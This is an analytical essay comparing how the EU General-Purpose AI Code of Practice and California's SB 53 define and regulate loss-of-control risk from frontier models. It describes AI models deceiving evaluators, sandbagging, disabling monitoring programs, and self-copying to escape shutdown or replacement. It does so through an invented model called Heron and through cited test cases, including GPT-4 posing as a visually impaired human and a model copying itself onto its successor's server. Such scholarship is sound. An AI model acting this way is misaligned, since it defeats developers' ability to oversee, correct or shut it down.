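# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53 define loss-of-control risk

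## The two legal texts and whom they bind

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) are legal texts from 2025 about severe risks from the most capable AI models, including the risk that people lose control of a model. In the Code, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it. Both texts concern general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and the companies that develop them.

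The fear of losing control of AI is older than either text. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier California bill, opens with that passage. The employees' fear is clear, but lawmakers needed wording from which a company could work out what to do and when. The letter's warning does not specify when an engineer should hold back a release or when a company lawyer must report odd behaviour in the logs to a regulator.

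### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Its chapter on general-purpose models places the strictest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

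Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model can enter this class in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total. Or the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

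The provider of such a model then has four duties under *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website about the Act. It must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models;
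- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Neither article mentions loss of control. They also do not specify how much assessment is enough, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave as the reason for having a code.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill this gap. The AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draft a code, with support from civil society, industry, academics and independent experts. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the duties in the Act. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules, which gave developers some reason to take part.

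Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It went through three drafts and came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in Article 56. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. That chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

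The Code creates no new obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025). Companies may choose to sign it, and can then point to it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Under Article 55, codes of practice only help to demonstrate compliance, while harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards, provide a "presumption of conformity". CSET therefore overstated the Code's legal status when it wrote that signatories enjoy that presumption. The Code's own objectives, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory could in principle follow every measure and still breach the Act.

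Signing the Code makes dealing with the regulator easier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that hasn't signed can therefore write its own definition of loss of control, but it should expect to explain how that definition differs from the Code's.

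Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, so a revised definition would presumably not bind a company that declined to sign again.

### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. An earlier copy of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories, and the current version lists 21. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, the signatories that matter most for loss of control, have remained on the list. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter probably has little practical effect on them, since the Commission describes it as relevant to only a small number of providers.

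Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The list of signatories does not include Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

The Act also applies to companies that have not signed the Code. If Meta has a model in the systemic-risk class on the EU market, Article 55 binds it just as it binds OpenAI. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the rules apply to anyone who places a model on that market, wherever they are based.

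### SB 53 and the bill before it

SB 53 is a statute, so it binds every developer that meets its definitions, whether or not they agree to it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53* (2025). The Legislature's opening findings list loss of control, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as a possible source of catastrophic risk. The operative part relies mostly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act also protects employees who raise concerns.

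SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own thresholds and safeguards and then "comply with" what it has written. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer has to stop. The EU duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies regardless of what a developer's framework contains. In California, most of what a developer must do comes from its framework, and so depends heavily on how it reads the definition of catastrophic risk.

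SB 53 is much less demanding than SB 1047, an earlier bill that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, carried through the Legislature in 2024. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly committee analysed that June covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Independent audits would have started in 2028. The bill would also have banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly defined as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

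Developers would have had to report safety incidents to a new state body within 72 hours. An incident counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm through a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the critical failure of controls, including those that limit the ability to modify a model. Problems with shutting down or modifying a model, and models acting without instructions, are close to what the Code now means by loss of control.

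Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for regulation grounded in evidence about where AI systems were heading. The working group that followed recommended whistleblower protection, among other things. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the 2025 bill dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, duties before training, annual audits and 72-hour deadline. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The second objection was weaker than it sounds, at least against the June 2024 text, which required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, names loss of control as a danger but does not require any developer to be able to shut down its model.

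### Which models and companies are covered

Both texts use training computation as a stand-in for capability, with lines a factor of ten apart.

| | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Effect of crossing it | A presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may contest | The model is a "frontier model", with no procedure for contesting this |
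| Models below the line | The Commission may designate them | Outside the act |
| Heavier duties | None based on revenue | For developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
| Who can move the line | The Commission, by delegated act | The Legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

In the EU, the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has all four duties of Article 55 unless it can show, from the model's actual capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes this exception. California's SB 53 does not cover the same model.

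Now suppose that a start-up with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Both texts apply, but California requires only a basic transparency report, incident reports and honesty about the risks. The start-up needs no safety framework and owes the public no summary of its risk assessments. (The Future of Privacy Forum's account has every frontier developer publishing such summaries, but the statute reserves them for large ones.)

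The EU threshold may turn out to be too low. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter attached a statement to it, included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, use other measures besides computation, or create a fast way to contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time. As of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, it was still 10^25.

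California's Legislature had the opposite concern, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the act covers. The act schedules no such review for "catastrophic risk", the term that defines what those developers must guard against.

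### When the duties began

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for new models and begins in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties started.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Less than a week earlier, on 27 July 2026, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus had come into force, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now apply from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) listed "loss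 of human control" among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must now address. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

SB 53 had no such grace period. Its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and OES must publish annual summaries of reported incidents from January 2027.

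### Three jobs for one definition

Companies use the definition of risk in these texts to decide what to plan for, what to assess before release, and what to report afterwards. Wording that suits one of these purposes can be a poor fit for another.

The Code and SB 53 both require developers to start with a safety framework, a document setting out how they will assess and limit severe risks. Developers often write it before a particular model exists. Under the Code, the framework includes risk tiers (levels of risk fixed in advance), the safeguards each tier calls for, and an estimate of when the company expects a model to pass the highest tier reached so far. SB 53 also requires large developers to include thresholds and safeguards, along with their approach to risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight inside the company. At this stage, the definition of loss of control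 serves as a list of topics to cover. It can be fairly loose because developers fill in the detail, but this also lets them do so in ways that suit themselves.

Assessment before release needs a more precise definition, because someone must be able to turn the definition into a test and know beforehand which results would be cause for concern. A signatory to the Code must identify the systemic risks from its model, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must complete the process at least once before placing the model on the EU market. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its assessments no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. It must also send OES a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months.

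Reporting leaves the least room for error of the three, because staff must decide whether an event counts as a reportable incident before they have all the facts. In California they have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 55 requires a report on a serious incident "without undue delay".

Each text uses one term for the risks a company must plan for and assess, and another, separately defined, for the incidents it must report. The EU terms are "systemic risk" and "serious incident", and the California terms are "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". A model can therefore do something described in its developer's framework without the developer having to report it. Loss of control is one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, but only if it causes death or bodily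 injury.

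## The Code's definition and the duties attached to it

The final text of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as risks "from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ..." A second sentence lists eight things that such risks "may emerge from", such as deception and self-replication. Signatories have to build their tests, thresholds and safeguards around these two sentences, and several of the words in them have more than one plausible meaning.

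### The wording

The definition does not specify which humans must lose control. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the developer can no longer shut down the copies, but each person who runs one can. This is a loss of control if "humans" means the developer, but not if it means people in general. The second reading is probably better, since the chapter accepts downloadable weights as a normal way to release a model. On that reading, ordinary theft falls outside the definition, because a thief who can direct the model is a human with control over it. The chapter has separate security commitments for theft.

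The Code does not quantify "reliably". All current models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so on a literal reading people cannot reliably direct any of them. The drafters presumably meant something more serious, because the same appendix separately lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk. Each signatory still has to decide how often a stop command must work. If it works 99 times in 100, a company that tells a thousand copies of a coding agent to stop can expect ten to keep running.

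Because of the "or" in "direct, modify, or shut down", losing any one of the three abilities meets the definition. Directing a model means getting it to follow instructions. Modifying it means changing how it behaves, usually by training it further. A model could be easy to shut down and still keep its old aims through every round of retraining, so a developer can't rule out the risk just by showing that the model can be shut down.

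The chapter's glossary generally defines "model" to include every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced version and the same version with few or no safeguards. A company must therefore consider versions that its researchers use but its customers never see. The chapter applies to models and not to the products built on them, but signatories should consider the software and computing power that a model is likely to have around it. The same model poses a greater loss-of-control risk when it can run commands and spend a company's money than when it can only answer questions.

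Some of the eight sources are capabilities, meaning things a model can do. Others are propensities, meaning things it tends to do. The full list is:

- misalignment with human intent or values, where a model works towards something other than what people want;
- self-reasoning, such as working out that it is in a test;
- self-replication, or making copies of itself;
- self-improvement;
- deception;
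- resistance to goal modification, such as acting to keep its aims when people try to retrain it;
- power-seeking behaviour, for instance gaining more access or computing power than its task needs;
- creating or improving other AI models or systems autonomously.

Deception is the only one of these with its own glossary entry. The glossary defines it as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others", and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms or otherwise undermines oversight. The definition doesn't require intent, so an evaluator can show that a model scores worse when it has signs that it is being tested, without settling whether it meant to mislead anyone. But the definition is so broad that it also covers a model that confidently repeats the same false claim to every user, which few people would call a step towards losing control.

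### How harm enters the definition

Neither sentence mentions an amount of harm, so a model that escaped its developer's control would meet the definition even if it caused no deaths or damage.

Severity enters the definition through the AI Act, which defines risk in Article 3(2) in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer to the businesses and users downstream. Under Recital (i) of the chapter, signatories who are in doubt are to interpret the list of risks "in good faith" in light of both definitions.

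This rule settles easy cases, such as a customer-service chatbot that ignores the word "stop". Its user loses control of it for a minute, but nobody could honestly call that a systemic risk. A model that copied itself to an outside server and sat idle is a harder case. It has hurt no one, but risk concerns what might happen next, so a signatory acting in good faith would have trouble excluding it.

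The Act's own definition is also vague. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* finds that it allows two interpretations, each with difficulties over where a risk originates and how far it must affect the EU market. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the drafting groups favoured a narrow scope and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that view, a developer whose model is two years behind the leaders would have to address fewer risks, even if it had trouble controlling the model.

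The definition is in Appendix 1, as part of a wider taxonomy that signatories use to find other systemic risks and analyse the sources of each.

| Part of the taxonomy | Contents | Entries that bear on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Major accidents, harm to critical infrastructure, concentration of power |
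| Essential characteristics | Specific to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the EU market, able to spread at scale | All of them |
| Contributing characteristics | Grows with capability, grows with reach, fast, cascading, hard to reverse, large effect from few actors or events | Mainly speed and difficulty of reversal |
| Capabilities | 14 entries | Evading human oversight, operating autonomously, long-term planning, automating AI research |
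| Propensities | 10 entries | Misalignment, "colluding" with other AI systems, lawlessness |
| Circumstances | 13 entries | Access to tools, level of human oversight, weak infrastructure security, lack of explainability |

"Lawlessness" here means acting without reasonable regard to the duties that the law would impose on a person in the same position. The drafters put quotation marks around "colluding", "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in the list of propensities, apparently to avoid attributing human motives to software, but they did not put them around "power-seeking behaviour" in the definition of loss of control.

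### What "specified" does

Loss of control is one of the Code's four "specified" systemic risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory identifies any other systemic risks by listing what could go wrong under the five types of risk, examining the nature and sources of each risk, and deciding whether it is systemic. The four specified risks count as systemic automatically, so Mistral, for example, cannot skip the analysis of loss of control by deciding that it is irrelevant to its model. It may still conclude from that analysis that the probability is very low.

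Because of the label, a signatory must also write risk tiers for loss of control later in the process. It can sometimes judge other risks by its own criteria instead, if tiers do not suit them.

The Code's definition and duties bind only signatories. In a note to the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in the Office's guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for signatories and non-signatories. The list stayed in the Code, so a non-signatory such as Meta has to apply the Act's general definition but can dispute whether it covers loss of control.

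### How the definition changed

The first of the Code's three drafts came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) defined loss of control as "issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models", which is close to circular. It listed the use of AI to automate AI research as a separate risk. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made automated research part of loss of control and renamed the risk "loss of human oversight". The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored the original name, with the explanation that stakeholders had found it clearer.

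| Version | Ability that people lose | Harm named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | To control "powerful autonomous" models | None |
| December 2024 | To oversee and control "powerful autonomous" models | Threats to public safety, or other systemic risks |
| March 2025 | To oversee and control "autonomous" models | Large-scale safety or security threats, or other systemic risks |
| July 2025 | To reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None |

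The final wording is easier to test. An evaluator can give a model a stop command, or retrain it and check whether its behaviour has changed, whereas "inability to oversee and control" doesn't suggest any particular experiment. The final wording is also broader because the model no longer has to be autonomous, so it would cover a model that only gives advice and talks its operators out of replacing it.

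The final text dropped some useful detail from the third draft, which expressly covered loss of control through "intentional modifications", such as deliberately training a model to resist shutdown. The final text neither expressly includes nor excludes this. Its main sentence is broad enough to cover such cases, since people lose the ability to shut the model down whoever is to blame, and developers of downloadable models would be unwise to ignore the possibility.

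The third draft listed its examples of loss of control after the words "This includes", and the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. The final text keeps "This includes" for the other three specified risks but uses "may emerge from" for loss of control. A signatory could therefore argue that it needs to examine only those of the eight sources that plausibly apply to its model.

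Unlike the second and third drafts, the final text has no notes on what changed and why, so it is unclear why the drafters dropped the reference to large-scale threats. They may have thought that the Act's definition of systemic risk already covered such threats.

Several critics objected to the choice of risks. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. Hugging Face, which runs the largest online library of open models, made a more practical complaint in its *EU AI Act* comments on the same draft. It argued that developers who put most of their effort into the draft's chosen categories would neglect risks with better evidence behind them, or handle those risks without regard to context.

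The third draft moved further in the direction these critics disliked. The second draft had kept large-scale illegal discrimination on its compulsory list, but the third moved discrimination and other rights risks to a list for "potential consideration". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), warned that rights would appear in the Code only for information. The drafters said in the third draft that the omitted risks were serious but that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better. In the final text, fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk that signatories must examine, but no rights risk is on the automatic list.

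An uncertain probability is a weak reason for leaving a risk off the list, though CDT had a point about evidence in 2024. The Code requires an estimate of probability, so a signatory that thinks loss of control is very unlikely can record and defend that estimate. The complaint about rights is stronger, because a signatory's own process can leave out discrimination altogether, even though the Act names fundamental rights as plainly as safety.

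### From scenarios to a decision

Commitments 1 to 5 of the chapter lead from the definition to a decision about whether to go ahead with a model. The following example uses an invented model, Heron, and invented figures. Heron can write and run software for hours without help. Its developer has signed the Code and wants to sell Heron as a coding agent and use it in-house to help train a successor.

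The developer starts with its safety framework, which it must approve within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. While Heron is still in training, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as each time training compute doubles.

It also has to write scenarios for how people might lose control of Heron. The Code requires an "appropriate" number in "appropriate" detail, which leaves a good deal to the company. Heron's developer writes two:

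- Heron is working on the company's training cluster. A monitoring program keeps interrupting its task, so it disables the program, and staff do not notice for a week.
- Heron copies its weights to a rented server and goes on running there after staff shut down the original.

Before testing Heron, the company gathers evidence that is not specific to the model, such as research papers, incident databases and interviews with experts. It then runs evaluations, which the Code requires to be at least state of the art and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, for which the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum in most cases. Qualified outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the company searches for them early and cannot find any. Testers should give Heron the tools it will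 have in real use, so a trial in a bare chat window would not be enough.

Testing for loss of control has an extra difficulty, because the model may be able to undermine the test. The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Suppose that Heron completes 35% of a set of machine-learning projects that each take a human expert eight hours. The team trains a copy of Heron on similar projects, and the copy completes 60%. Heron may have been unused to the format or holding back. The company should use the higher figure to measure capability in either case, but the reason for the gap matters a great deal for loss of control, because holding back in a test is the glossary's own example of deception. The company would have to investigate further, perhaps by reading the model's written reasoning or by making the same tasks look less like a test.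 Even the best available methods may fail to detect sandbagging by a sufficiently capable model.

Next, the company works out how each scenario could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity. To copy itself, Heron would have to find credentials, move a very large file unnoticed and pay for computing elsewhere. The estimate may be a probability distribution, but the Code also accepts a pair of labels, and Heron's developer uses "unlikely" and "high". An outsider can't tell whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, though nobody has much data to support a more precise estimate.

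The company then compares its results with its risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they may also include propensities. At least one tier must lie beyond what Heron has reached.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what such tiers might look like. A model reaches the AI research tier if it completes, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. The sabotage tier covers models that could undermine critical processes inside an AI company, for example by subverting monitoring or planting hidden flaws in a successor. METR presents these tiers as samples, not requirements of the Code. A signatory would need to develop the sabotage tier further before using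 it, because METR describes the outcomes to avoid but gives only a rough idea of how to measure whether a model could cause them.

At 60%, Heron has reached the AI research tier, so its developer has to add a harder tier, such as projects that take an expert a month. If Heron had scored 45%, whether it had reached the tier would have depended on the safety margin. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail, but it gives no figure. If the score could be off by ten points either way, a careful developer would treat 45% as reaching the tier.

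Basing tiers on capability suits weapons risks, because if a model can help make a weapon, somebody is likely to ask it to. It suits loss of control less well, because two models with the same skills fall in the same tier even if only one of them disables monitoring programs that get in its way. The drafters' choice is still defensible. Capability is easier to measure, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, which would make a tier based on good behaviour misleading. Propensities also figure in the evaluations and the estimate of probability. But a company can meet the rule on tiers without including propensities in them, even though propensities are what most distinguish a dangerous model from a merely capable one.

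Reaching a tier does not by itself make the risk unacceptable, because the company's framework also describes the safeguards for each tier. METR's sample safeguards for using such a model in-house include limits on what it can access, monitoring of its changes to code, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company. The Code's examples include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and defending against its ability to subvert its other safeguards. Heron's developer restricts the model's permissions, adds a second monitoring program and tests the result. Heron still finds a way to switch the monitoring off in three of 200 trials, and the company decides that this is unacceptable.

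Under the Code it must now hold back the development, sale and use of Heron until the risk is acceptable. "Use" includes the developer's own, so the company can't keep Heron off the market and let it go on training the successor. It has to add safeguards and assess Heron again. (Retraining Heron is itself a kind of development, and the Code presumably allows development that reduces the risk.)

The company could also have decided that three in 200 was acceptable, provided that it could justify this to the AI Office. Earlier drafts gave companies less discretion. The first called for a tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The second kept this idea but called the risk "unacceptable", and asked for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final text has no common scale, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each written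 their own thresholds. The same result could therefore stop a release at one company and not at another. According to the European Commission, a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office is meant to help signatories apply the Code more consistently, and it might narrow such differences in time.

If Heron goes on sale, its developer must keep monitoring it and give outside evaluators free access to it, including its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Separate rules cover the reporting of serious incidents.

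### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

A developer can skip some of this work for a model that is no riskier than one it already understands. Suppose that Heron eventually passes its assessment and the company builds Heron Lite, a cheaper version. Heron can serve as the "safe reference model" if the AI Office has received the report on it, the company knows enough about how it works, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Heron Lite then counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to loss of control if:

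- the company foresees no materially different scenario for losing control of it;
- it scores no higher than Heron, within a negligible margin, on relevant light-weight benchmarks;
- the company knows of no difference, including in propensities or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The Code's official text, which prevails over unofficial editions, requires only that the benchmarks be "relevant". Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the drafters, has a stricter condition that the benchmarks cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.

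Under the exemption, the company must still assess Heron Lite for loss of control and write scenarios. It does not have to get outside evaluators to test the model before release, give them access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model.

This is sensible for a smaller copy of a well-studied model, but the conditions give less assurance about loss of control than about, say, biological weapons. Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, so if a cheaper training method made Heron Lite more inclined to hide its reasoning, its scores might not show it. The last condition might not catch the change either, because it covers only differences that the company knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect. Outside evaluators would be well placed to discover it, but the exemption lets the company leave them out.

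Models released before the final Code can also serve as references, even if they never went through the Code's process. This matters less as those models age, because a new model that beats them on benchmarks can't rely on them. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. If Heron lost its status because of a flaw, Heron Lite could stay on sale for those six months before any outsider had to test it.

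## SB 53's clause on a model evading control

SB 53's main term is "catastrophic risk", which it defines by harm. A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is one of three kinds of conduct that can create this risk. The other two are giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The Code defines loss of control by an ability that people lose and doesn't specify an amount of harm.

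### The conditions for a catastrophic risk

The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces with the rest of the act. The danger that a model will evade control is a catastrophic risk only if all of these conditions hold:

- the risk is foreseeable and material;
- the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model would materially contribute to the harm;
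- the harm is large enough, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and losses above $1 billion;
- the harm arises from a single incident;
- in that incident, a frontier model evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk that fails any condition is outside the definition, however alarming the model's behaviour. Suppose Heron, the invented coding agent, copies itself to a rented server and sits idle. It has evaded its developer's control, but this is a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to mass injury or enormous losses.

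The developer's activity must materially contribute to the harm. This is usually easy to show, since the harm could not have happened if the developer had not built the model. The listed activities include storage and use, so the definition also covers models that have never left the company.

"Foreseeable" is harder to interpret. A developer that never tested whether its model would evade control might claim that nobody could have foreseen the evasion. That defence would be weak, because the Legislature's findings name loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk.

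### How much harm, and how likely

The thresholds for harm are precise, but they produce some odd results.

| Foreseeable harm | Large enough? |
|---|---|
| 50 people seriously injured | No |
| 51 people seriously injured | Yes |
| 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries | Yes, if deaths and injuries add up, as the wording suggests |
| 50 deaths and $990 million in property damage | No, because the act doesn't combine the two measures |
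| $1.2 billion in property lost in one incident | Yes |
| $400 million lost in each of three incidents | No |

The difference between 50 and 51 injuries matters more after an event, when the developer has to decide whether it must report what happened, than during planning. Before release, the developer is estimating what might happen, and a failure that could injure 50 people could almost certainly injure 51.

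The single-incident rule has more effect on loss of control, because a model outside anyone's control could do its damage gradually. If copies of Heron drained accounts at three banks over one weekend, a court might well treat the thefts as one incident. If the thefts were months apart, the developer could argue that they were three incidents. The harm could also come long after the evasion. Suppose Heron copies itself to an outside server in March and the copy wrecks a factory in June. The harm has to arise from an incident that involves evading control, so someone would have to decide whether the incident lasted three months.

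The act sets no cut-off for probability. Heron's developer might estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape that would kill 100,000 people, and an even chance of a smaller failure that would seriously injure 60. If it considered only probability, it might dismiss the escape as immaterial. But the expected toll is 100 deaths from the escape and 30 serious injuries from the smaller failure. Considering severity as well seems to fit a law about catastrophes better, though the text doesn't require it.

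The act also doesn't specify the period over which to measure the risk, or whether to add up the risks from several models. If a company released ten models, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%. But a company that judged each model separately could call all ten risks immaterial.

### What "evading" and "control" mean

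SB 53 defines "affiliate", "property" and "model weight", but not "evading" or "control".

"Evading" suggests that the model does something. If a fault in a data centre leaves staff unable to stop Heron, they have lost control of it in the Code's sense, but Heron hasn't evaded anything. The case is harder if Heron disables a monitoring program because the program keeps interrupting its task. Heron has then got around a safeguard, though nothing suggests it was trying to escape.

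The act probably doesn't require that a model have the purpose of escaping control. Its findings list loss of control among the dangers that arise from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and a malfunction can occur without any purpose. Under another provision, courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its aims. A purpose test would also be hard to apply, since experts would have to testify about what software was trying to do.

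The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives examples of what it calls rudimentary abilities "to evade human oversight". In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. In another, a model that was due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for the new version. Other models tried to hack the opposing program when they were losing at chess. The researchers could presumably have stopped all of these experiments at any time. If lawmakers had such cases in mind, a model can evade control under the clause by defeating one safeguard, even if people can still switch it off. Staff examples are limited evidence of what a legislature meant, but there is little other evidence.

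The rest of the act makes the meaning of "control" less certain because it uses several similar phrases. The rules on incidents refer to "loss of control" and to deception that subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring", while the rules on internal use refer to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Courts often presume that different words in a statute have different meanings. On that basis, Heron would circumvent oversight by disabling the monitoring program, but it would evade control only if staff could no longer stop it.

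I think the broader reading is better supported, though, because the act describes circumventing oversight as a source of catastrophic risk. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves one of three listed kinds of conduct, and evading control is the one closest to circumventing oversight.

### The developer "or" the user

On an ordinary reading of "or", a model meets the condition if it evades either the developer's control or the user's. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, shortens the clause to "evading developer control". This omits the important case of a model that evades only its user's control, such as a shipping company's agent that ignores the company's instructions while its developer can still cut off access.

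The clause is hard to apply when the developer and the user want different things. Suppose that a criminal uses prompts to get past Heron's safeguards and directs it through an attack on a hospital network. On a literal reading of the clause, Heron is evading its developer's control, because it is following its user's instructions to do what its developer tried to prevent. But the developer could reply that it was the criminal who evaded control, using Heron as a tool. Under the Code's wording, this would probably not be a loss of control, since a human is directing the model throughout.

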